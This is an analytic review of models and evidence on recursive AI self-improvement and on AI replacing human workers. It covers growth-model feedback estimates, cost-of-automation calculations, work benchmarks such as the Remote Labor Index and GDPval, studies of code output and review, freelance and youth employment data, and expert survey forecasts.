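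The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because the length of a task doesn't fully determine whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may take an expert only an hour, but it requires judgement, which AI systems are weaker at and METR's timed software tasks barely test. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, perhaps the most serious obstacle. But it understates what could happen if AI became much better than people at choosing research directions, since it counts this only as a gain in efficiency.

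### The time each cycle takes

These models treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in cycles, using each system to help build the next. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth can become infinite in a finite time.

If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 12 cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite at every date, however quickly the gains grow. Suppose that β is 0.5 and each cycle adds A^1.5 to the current level A. Starting from 1, the levels after the first five cycles are 2, 4.8, 15, 76 and 740, which is faster than exponential growth.

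Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of the improvement cycles add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. The cycles must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough. The gains from each cycle can also get smaller, provided they still add up without limit. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI systems taking over the research that keeps Moore's law going. If they first double the speed of computers in two years, they can then work twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, with the total time never exceeding four years.

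Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but these improvements would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing better pre-training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Forethought replies that training runs could become shorter as algorithms improve. For instance, developers could use a 30-fold efficiency gain to cut training time to a third and make the model ten times larger. This would shorten cycles considerably, but it answers Ord's objection only if the gains continue without end.

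He expects growth to speed up while AI takes over more research and shortens the cycle. Once cycles can't get much shorter, growth might settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. The change could still be radical without an explosion in the mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times faster, developers would make a decade's progress every year.

Ord and Forethought both use r, but for different measures. Ord's r is the power of A in the equation for how fast A grows, 1 + λ − β. Forethought's r is the returns ratio, λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and Forethought's is 2. If λ is 1 and β is 2, Ord's r is 0 and Forethought's is 0.5. Both equal 1 at the threshold where growth becomes exponential.

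Ord also warns against inferring the long-run outcome from a short-term measurement, because returns may be high now and fall later, or the reverse. A returns ratio measured at 1.1 is some evidence that progress would accelerate, but it can't show how long the acceleration would last.

### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) measures how strongly AI progress currently feeds back into itself by multiplying three effects. The first, the returns ratio, is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve. Each is the percentage change in one quantity for a 1 percent change in another. If their product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without more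 people or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues put this threshold at a 15 percent gain in AI research productivity for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents came into use, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, that would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, compared with four at the threshold rate. On these figures, AI is already speeding up research substantially, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

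They add that the gain per point has been rising, so it could cross the threshold. In a July note published by METR (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, two of the researchers called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is therefore too small to be reassuring.

Even if AI research did accelerate, the benefits might not spread to work that is harder to score than code, such as management or medicine. Some improvements would also run out. Software that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Likewise, if training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, eliminating one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary growth spurts, which could look like the start of an explosion.

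The AI companies' own figures show a rapid rise in automation. Pouladian's *the bottleneck migrates* quotes Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that Claude did 80 percent of the research. If researchers spent 40 percent of their time writing code, and AI did all of that work instantly, they would have time for at most 1.7 times as much research. The gain would be smaller if they had to check the code.

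Anthropic has also tried to measure automation across all its research. Its researchers divided model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are closer to the input the growth models require than a count of lines of code is. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each one, so outsiders can't check the figures.

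Anthropic also benefits commercially from the impression that its models are speeding up research. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the company's account. METR reviewed the company's internal data and attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI's help, which gives the account some outside support. But a one-time speed-up doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come faster.

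To test that, researchers would need to know how much progress came from each rise in AI's contribution, and how much extra compute and staff went into that progress. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute laboratories use for research. They ask companies to publish the split of their research spending between people, data and experiments, and the share of technical advances that comes from AI.

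## Economic models of when human-level AI replaces workers

Employers can replace workers with AI long before it becomes superhuman or starts improving itself. The system only has to do a job well enough and cost less than the worker. When this happens depends on how much it costs to reach the reliability a job requires, and on how quickly that cost then falls.

### Rising costs and falling prices

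In the AI-Fizzle scenario that Aaronson and Barak described in 2023, steeply rising costs keep people cheaper than AI for most jobs. AI would still take over some work and raise productivity. But AI worth far more than the resources it uses might always be a couple of decades away, like nuclear fusion.

Genewein and colleagues think it highly plausible that cognitive work will instead become a commodity that many suppliers can offer, which they call "cognitive industrialization". This follows from their estimate that the cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, or from $1 billion to just under $1,000 in ten years. It doesn't require gains beyond human level, because it applies to work that AI can already do, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

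If algorithms stopped improving, better hardware alone would lower the $1 billion cost only to about $17 million in ten years. If hardware and algorithms both improved for five years and then stopped, the cost would fall to about $1 million. Genewein and colleagues think that some industrialization would follow even if their estimates were wrong by several factors of ten.

The two scenarios partly describe different kinds of work. If AI can do a job but costs a million times the worker's wage, and its price falls fourfold each year, it will match the wage in ten years. AI-Fizzle would therefore require a larger initial gap, or prices that stop falling early. But if no system can do a job reliably at any price, cheaper compute doesn't help until someone builds a better system.

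### When AI becomes cheaper than a worker

Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour, and AI costs $5,000 to do an hour of the same work equally well. If AI's price falls fivefold a year, it reaches $50 after 2.9 years. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate that better hardware alone would give, it takes 11.4 years. Measured price declines have varied widely between tests, so either rate could be wrong for a particular job.

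Suppose the $5,000 system makes 100 times as many errors as the job allows, so it needs two tenfold cuts in error. At the faster rate of price decline, these cuts add 2.9 years if each multiplies the running cost by ten, but only 0.9 years if each doubles it.

| What the job requires | Price falls fivefold a year | Price falls 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further cut in error | 2.9 years | 11.4 years |
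| Two tenfold cuts, each doubling the cost | 3.7 years | 14.8 years |
| Two tenfold cuts, each multiplying the cost by ten | 5.7 years | 22.7 years |

In this example, how fast prices fall matters more than how steeply the required effort rises. AI becomes cheaper than the worker sooner when effort rises steeply and prices fall fast than when no further effort is required and prices fall slowly.

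Real curves could be much steeper. In the corrected scaling law for language models, a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes about 750 times as many parameters. If running costs rose in proportion, two such cuts would add about eight years at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one. Loss does not reliably predict errors on a job, and developers can also reduce loss by training small models for longer. Still, the calculation shows how AI-Fizzle could happen even while prices fall.

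Once AI costs the same as a worker, it can quickly become much cheaper. At the faster rate, AI that costs $50 an hour now will cost $10 in a year and $2 in two years. A firm that keeps its staff because replacing them would save little may therefore decide differently a year later.

### Checking and partial automation

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose a model in which a firm gives a task to AI only if the total cost of compute, including failed attempts, and human time for review and correction is less than the cost of having a person do the task.

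Suppose someone paid $50 an hour must spend 15 minutes checking AI work that would have taken them an hour to do. Checking costs $12.50, so the AI must cost less than $37.50 to save money. If AI prices fall fivefold each year, the need for checking delays automation by only about two months, but a quarter of the paid hours remain. If checking takes as long as doing the work, even free AI saves no money. Checking may therefore limit how many jobs AI replaces much more than it delays the first replacements.

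*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats affordable checking and cheap output as separate conditions. Compute can grow quickly, but experts have limited time and need years of experience to judge difficult work. If their wages rise faster than their efficiency at checking, checking becomes more expensive even as AI gets cheaper. Firms would then have an incentive to use AI without adequate checking, so people may stop reviewing its work even where review is still needed.

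Firms can also automate part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often the cheapest choice, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, while the labour saved is roughly proportional to the uncertainty that AI removes. For example, a radiologist choosing among 16 equally likely diagnoses faces the equivalent of four yes-or-no questions. If AI narrows the list to two, one question remains, and under the model's assumptions she needs a quarter of the time.

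That assumption may be too favourable to AI. The last question may be the hardest, and she may want to recheck AI's answers to the others. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions didn't always make their diagnoses more accurate.

The researchers applied the model to 420 tasks that involve interpreting what a worker sees, in 263 occupations, and asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate such work must be. For firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves many firms. For example, no firm would spend $1 million to develop a system that saves it $50,000, but if a supplier spread that cost over 100 firms, each would pay $10,000.

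Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome. That conclusion seems too strong because their calculation takes the cost of computing as given. If that cost keeps falling, firms will find it worthwhile to buy more accuracy and leave less of each task to people. The 11 percent figure is better understood as an estimate for one set of prices and one type of AI.

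Li and colleagues also argue that systems equal to human workers will usually become worth building before better ones do, since further capability is much more expensive. If they are right, how steeply effort rises above human level has little effect on when AI replaces a worker. There are two exceptions, in which replacement could come earlier than a comparison of costs at equal quality would suggest. In a contest, a small advantage can justify a large extra cost. Developers also sell the same general model to many customers, so a firm may get better-than-human work without paying extra.

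### Tasks that AI leaves undone

Even very cheap AI can have a limited effect if it can't do the whole job. A bottleneck task is one that output can't do without and that limits the whole while people still have to do it. Barak's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives a simple version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. If people must still do a share ρ of the work, and AI makes the rest λ times as productive, then

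gain in output per worker = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If 25 percent of the work is not automated, output per worker can rise at most fourfold, because a worker who spent a quarter of her time on those tasks can now spend all of it on them. The gain is about 3.1-fold if AI is ten times as productive as a person at the rest of the work, and only 3.99-fold if it is 1,000 times as productive. Halving the unautomated share would double the maximum gain to eightfold. Superhuman performance at some tasks is therefore worth much less than human-level performance at all of them.

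The fourfold maximum limits output per worker, not job losses. Suppose productivity quadruples at a firm with 100 employees. The firm needs only 25 if its sales stay the same, but all 100 if its sales also quadruple. How many keep their jobs depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls and whether the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks.

Firms also need time to expand. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25 percent and recover after about seven years, as existing firms expand and new products appear. If firms could expand instantly, total hours wouldn't fall. In the long run, hours might still decline because richer people choose to work less. The model assumes that every new product needs some paid human work, an assumption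 that becomes less certain as AI learns to do more tasks.

The unautomated share could shrink quickly. Barak considers an industry in which the share of tasks longer than a given length is inversely proportional to that length. Each doubling of AI's time horizon then halves the share that people must still do. If the horizon doubles every six months, the industry goes from half automated to 97 percent automated in two years, and the maximum gain rises from twofold to 32-fold. Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive, partly because it ignores how long firms take to adopt technology. Over the past 80 years, automation has advanced by only a few percent of tasks a year.

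The fourfold limit also depends on AI being unable to make up for scarce human work. Debating Clancy in *The Great Inflection* (2023), Besiroglu argued that automation could increase output 10 to 100 times even if AI couldn't do 25 percent of tasks. He thinks a very large amount of automated work can partly compensate for a shortage of human work. For instance, if output rose as the 0.75 power of automated work, 100 times as much automated work would raise output about 32-fold. Such substitution could be realistic for an engineering firm that replaces some physical tests with simulations, but not for a restaurant that needs someone to carry plates.

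Clancy replied that earlier automation also freed people for other tasks, yet American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. He expects many small obstacles, including physical work, scarce materials, crops that take time to grow, licensing rules and audiences who want human performers. Besiroglu countered that investors would concentrate on automating the tasks that delayed the rest, because these would become the most valuable. He added that earlier machines each took over a narrow set of tasks, while advanced AI could take over many at once. Clancy's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would change suddenly, but it is weaker evidence about individual occupations with few such obstacles.

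### Wages when AI can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of paid work, given enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing. He uses "bottleneck" in a different sense, to mean work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, whether or not AI can do it. Possible examples are energy production, logistics and science. He calls other work "supplementary", meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. Crafts, hospitality and literature might be examples.

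In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, but some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Wages converge on the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, which is the value of what that compute could produce elsewhere. If each unit of compute would otherwise produce $10 an hour, a worker whose job would take three units earns $30 an hour. People who do supplementary work that AI hasn't taken over earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

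Wages then stop rising with the economy. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all workers. If the economy has 100 units, workers earn half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they earn 1 percent, although their pay hasn't fallen. As compute grows without limit, labour's share of income approaches zero.

More efficient AI doesn't necessarily reduce wages in this model. If every kind of work came to need half as much compute, replacing a worker would take half as many units of compute, but each unit would produce twice as much and so be worth twice as much. The worker's pay would stay the same. Her pay falls if the compute needed for her work drops by a larger proportion than the compute needed for other work.

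Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could in principle set up an economy without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market must pay them as a whole at least that much. The argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, such as land, because owners of AI could outbid workers for them. Many individual workers could also lose even if total wages don't fall.

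How suddenly workers lose out depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can make many workers replaceable at once. Pay then drops sharply for people whose last remaining task AI can now do. High running costs would therefore give workers more time to adjust, even if the eventual outcome were the same.

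### Comparative advantage

Another argument is that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because they would have a comparative advantage in some tasks. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a doctor who produces $200 of value in an hour-long appointment. AI could produce $1,000 in that appointment with one unit of compute, or $2,000 by using the same compute for electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so it is better for the doctor to see the patient, even though AI would do it better.

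The example requires limited compute, so that using it for one purpose means giving up another. Smith argues that abundance wouldn't remove this limit, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI. Restrepo disagrees about bottleneck work. As compute grew, AI would produce more engineering while the number of human doctors stayed the same, so additional engineering would lose value relative to medical care until it became worthwhile to use AI for both.

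The doctor might still find work after that, but her pay would depend on the price of AI. If an AI appointment cost $50 and patients valued hers at a fifth as much, she could charge about $10. Barnett (2025) argues more generally in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage implies people and AI can both gain from trade, but wages could still be too low to buy food.

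He bases his argument on a standard formula in which wages depend on how many workers share the available capital, such as factories and roads. Suppose output grows as the 0.6 power of labour and the 0.4 power of capital. If AI increases the number of workers 100-fold and capital stays the same, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages don't change. But suppose land, which can't expand, accounts for a tenth of output, and capital's exponent falls to 0.3. Then the same growth in workers and capital lowers wages by 37 percent.

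Better technology could offset these losses, and Barnett thinks it might keep wages high for many years. He expects wages to fall eventually because innovation must slow near physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. He guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. But he points out that people could still live well on dividends or government payments.

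Smith accepts that his argument has a similar condition. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because the land and human labour they needed became more profitable elsewhere. People could face the same problem if AI's owners outbid them for energy and land. Smith thinks chip production may limit AI before energy does, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. In a repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he still supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

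Comparative advantage is a good reason to think people would still have something useful to do, but it gives little reason to expect enough well-paid jobs. The forum posts *Why I'm worried about job loss* and *On comparative advantage and AGI* also make this point about jobs.

### Four combinations of effort and headroom

How steeply effort rises with capability affects how soon AI can do a job and how quickly it improves afterwards. The headroom above human level affects whether workers can compete by accepting lower pay. Someone who charges less than AI may still find customers if AI's work isn't much better, but may be unable to sell their work at any price if AI's is far better. For example, a manufacturer with an excellent chip design has no use for a much worse one, even if it is free.

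| | Low headroom | High headroom |
|---|---|---|
| **Steep effort** | AI may remain too unreliable or expensive for a long time, so people keep most jobs, as in AI-Fizzle. If it reaches human quality and running costs fall, it replaces workers mainly because it is cheaper. | AI may stay near human level for years. Firms replace workers where human quality is enough and AI is cheaper. They pay for superhuman systems only where small improvements are very valuable. |
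| **Shallow effort** | AI soon matches people but then improves little. It competes on price and speed, which quickly puts pressure on wages for the same work. | AI soon does much better work than people. Accepting lower wages may not save their jobs, and employment depends on bottleneck tasks, scarce compute and customers who prefer people. |

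## Measured effects on tasks, firms and jobs

Economic models describe how AI could replace workers, and researchers have begun to measure how much it has. They have tested AI on work that clients once paid for, tracked how programmers' output changes when they use AI, and compared employment across jobs that AI can do to different degrees.

### Whole freelance projects

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. Each consists of a brief, any files the client supplied and the finished work. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

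An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent. Those projects made up 1.2 percent of the total value, so they were cheaper than average. The judges found 46 percent of all AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36 percent incomplete. In one typical failure, the agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

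Within a year the best rate had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the increase may come from changes in how the agents were run. These agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications and a second AI system to criticise their drafts. According to Brand and Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), the first agents had only one hour and little relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent with much more time and software than the first agents, so those two changes don't explain the later rise.

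The best systems can probably do more than this by now. Fable 5 is first on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but the leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 41.4 percent for Astra and 17.4 percent for Fable 5. These figures come from Astra's developer, but the difference is large.

Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, and clients couldn't tell in advance which projects would succeed, each acceptable result would cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking it, compared with the $633 a professional charged on average. Fable 5's actual cost is lower than $950 because most projects finished under the limit. At a 50 percent success rate, each acceptable result would cost at most $300 before checking, less than half the professional's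 price.

### Office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports results much more favourable to AI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client as a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by an AI and a professional, and chose the better one or called a tie.

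In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of these comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, and OpenAI later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra did not include GDPval.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations |
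| Source of the tasks | Past freelance projects | Tasks written by experts |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% |

Since GPT-5.5 took both tests, most of the gap must come from differences between the tests, probably mainly in the kind of work they include. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results judges can see or hear, which favours multimedia work, and language models are weaker at that than at text. For example, its designers left out back-end programming because judges couldn't easily evaluate it in a web browser.

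The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index did not fall as the time a professional needed went up, so project length probably does not explain the failures. Models failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. METR's time horizon, which comes mostly from software tasks, may therefore be a poor guide to when AI can do other kinds of work.

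The two tests also have different pass marks. A GDPval expert picks the better of two pieces of work, while a judge for the Remote Labor Index decides whether a client would accept the whole delivery, so one missing or broken file can be enough to fail it. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead of people, the AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. Clients who buy such work from AI would still have to pay a person to check it.

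Neither test covers work that depends on talking to other people, or the effort of finding out what a client or manager wants. GDPval's prompts contain all the necessary background, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less of it. A score of 84.9 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 85 percent of the work in those 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI scores highly, people in these jobs will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

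A third test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, gives results between these two. It covers 122 long professional tasks from 55 industries. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass rate of 45.9 percent and an average score of 77.4 percent. The average score probably includes partial credit, which would mean that the best models often do most of a task without completing it.

### More code, few more releases

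Programmers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can follow AI's effect from the first draft to the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines activity records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on which AI tools they used. It compares developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not.

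Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity by the number of commits, or saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised it by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. The effect on published software was much smaller. According to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI started 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. Quartz (2026), covering the May version of the study, reports an even wider gap for the newest tools, with 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

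They attribute the gap to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one cannot easily replace the other. If the two are equally important at the start and human effort stays fixed, the standard formula implies that 2.8 times as much AI effort raises output by 24 percent, and that an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 percent.

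The gap therefore fits the idea that bottleneck tasks limit the gains from AI, but other explanations also fit. A commit written with AI may be worth less than one written by hand, in which case productivity never rose by 180 percent. Some releases may come later. Developers may also adopt AI tools just before a busy period, and matching them with similar colleagues can't fully correct for this. If people have no more time to use apps, the lack of any rise in total use could reflect limited demand rather than slow human work.

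*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that responded to a bottleneck in human review by relying more on AI review. The company had set its developers a target of doubling their output. AI came to write about 90 percent of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent.

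On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicted this outcome, on the grounds that cheap output gives firms a reason to check less of it. But AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. The growth figures compare the company with itself in early 2025, so they include the effects of anything else that changed there. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean a better product.

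### Small freelance contracts

A client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting work, so freelance markets may show displacement earlier than payrolls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The data company Vollna counted 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation.

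In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent and all postings by 19.1 percent. Entry-level postings therefore fell by about 13 percent relative to the platform as a whole. This relative fall is more informative than the raw one because clients may also have left Upwork for a competitor or cut their budgets, but it can't show that AI did the work that was no longer posted.

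AI could have caused much of the decline even while failing most projects on the Remote Labor Index, because a client who can get a poster or a product description almost for free may accept one that is worse than a professional's. Employers and clients can therefore replace people before AI reaches professional quality, where they were paying for more quality than they needed.

AI has also created freelance work. On Upwork, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent in a year, while average income per contract fell 13 percent, so total income from these contracts rose about 65 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding. The people who lost freelance work to AI may not get the new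 work, since nearly half of the AI-related postings in IT and networking required expert experience.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on ordinary employment comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used its records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as customer service, was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

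The 19 percent figure is relative to less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, for example, a 19 percent gap would mean a fall of about 11 percent in the exposed ones. Much of the adjustment may also have come from firms hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

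In an earlier version from November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a relative decline of 16 percent after controlling for events that affected whole firms. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work rather than assist the worker, and it showed up mainly in the number of jobs, not in pay. This is some evidence that people won't keep their jobs by accepting lower wages, although pay often adjusts slowly.

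Critics have proposed other causes. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. Controlling for firm-wide events answers part of this objection, since a firm that cuts all its staff equally produces no gap between occupations. But if expensive borrowing led firms to cancel software projects in particular, exposed junior staff would be hit hardest, and the control wouldn't remove that effect. Remote work could also be a cause, since many exposed jobs can be done from home and firms may hire fewer beginners if they are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their result holds when they exclude technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely, which weakens both explanations.

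The timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the only cause. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and firms could hardly have reorganised their work around it within weeks. Interest rates also rose in both countries that year. But the gap was still widening in 2026, years after the rise in interest rates, when AI had become far more capable. Most plausibly, something else started the decline and AI has since added to it.

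As the think tank Brookings explains, such studies combine employment records with estimates of how exposed each occupation is to AI. They don't show which employers used it. To link AI more firmly to young people's weaker employment, researchers would need to know whether that weakness occurred mainly at firms that adopted AI.

### Steep costs or slow adoption

The slow displacement of workers so far is compatible with two explanations. The effort needed to make AI more reliable may rise so steeply that AI is still too expensive or error-prone for most jobs. Or AI may already be good and cheap enough for many jobs, and firms have been slow to reorganise. Total employment looks much the same in both cases, but only in the second would job losses continue without further improvement in AI.

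Tracking paid hours in a particular kind of work after AI can do it for less than people charge would distinguish steep effort from slow adoption. The cost of AI should include failed attempts and checking, and its work should meet the quality customers require. If hours hold steady only where AI still costs more, steep effort is the better explanation. If they hold steady for years after AI becomes cheaper, and fall first at the firms that use it most, slow adoption is the better explanation.

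The evidence differs by type of work. AI systems would fail most projects on the Remote Labor Index even if they were free, so slow adoption can't be the main reason people still do them. Small writing and translation contracts have declined quickly, perhaps because a single client can decide to use AI without reorganising anything. GDPval suggests that AI can produce many of the documents in most office jobs, but its scores don't measure the cost of the whole job, which includes gathering the background and checking the result.

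## What expert surveys and forecasts say

Surveys and forecasts draw on knowledge that isn't in published data, such as researchers' experience of what has become easy or hard. But most survey respondents give a date or probability without explaining it, so we usually can't tell how much effort they expect each further gain to take.

### When machines could do every task

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and consider what is feasible, not what firms would adopt. This is a much stricter standard than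 human-level AI, which only has to match a typical competent person across most cognitive tasks.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and that about 10 percent replied. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of each milestone. The 2023 figures, and the 2022 figure for occupations, come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

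| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in wording and definitions may contribute.

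AI Impacts gives each participant a random selection of questions, so different people may have answered the two questions without anyone contradicting themselves. Random selection also makes it unlikely that one group was simply more optimistic. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well-defined, like a test question, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a plumber, whose work includes physical skill, responsibility and dealing with customers. Respondents may also find it easier to think of one occupation that would be hard to automate than one task. These explanations are plausible but untested.

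*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 2023 gap as a framing effect, but describes the first milestone as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person. The actual question was about every task. A long gap would make sense under the paper's description, because the last few professions could take decades, but this doesn't explain the gap found with the actual question.

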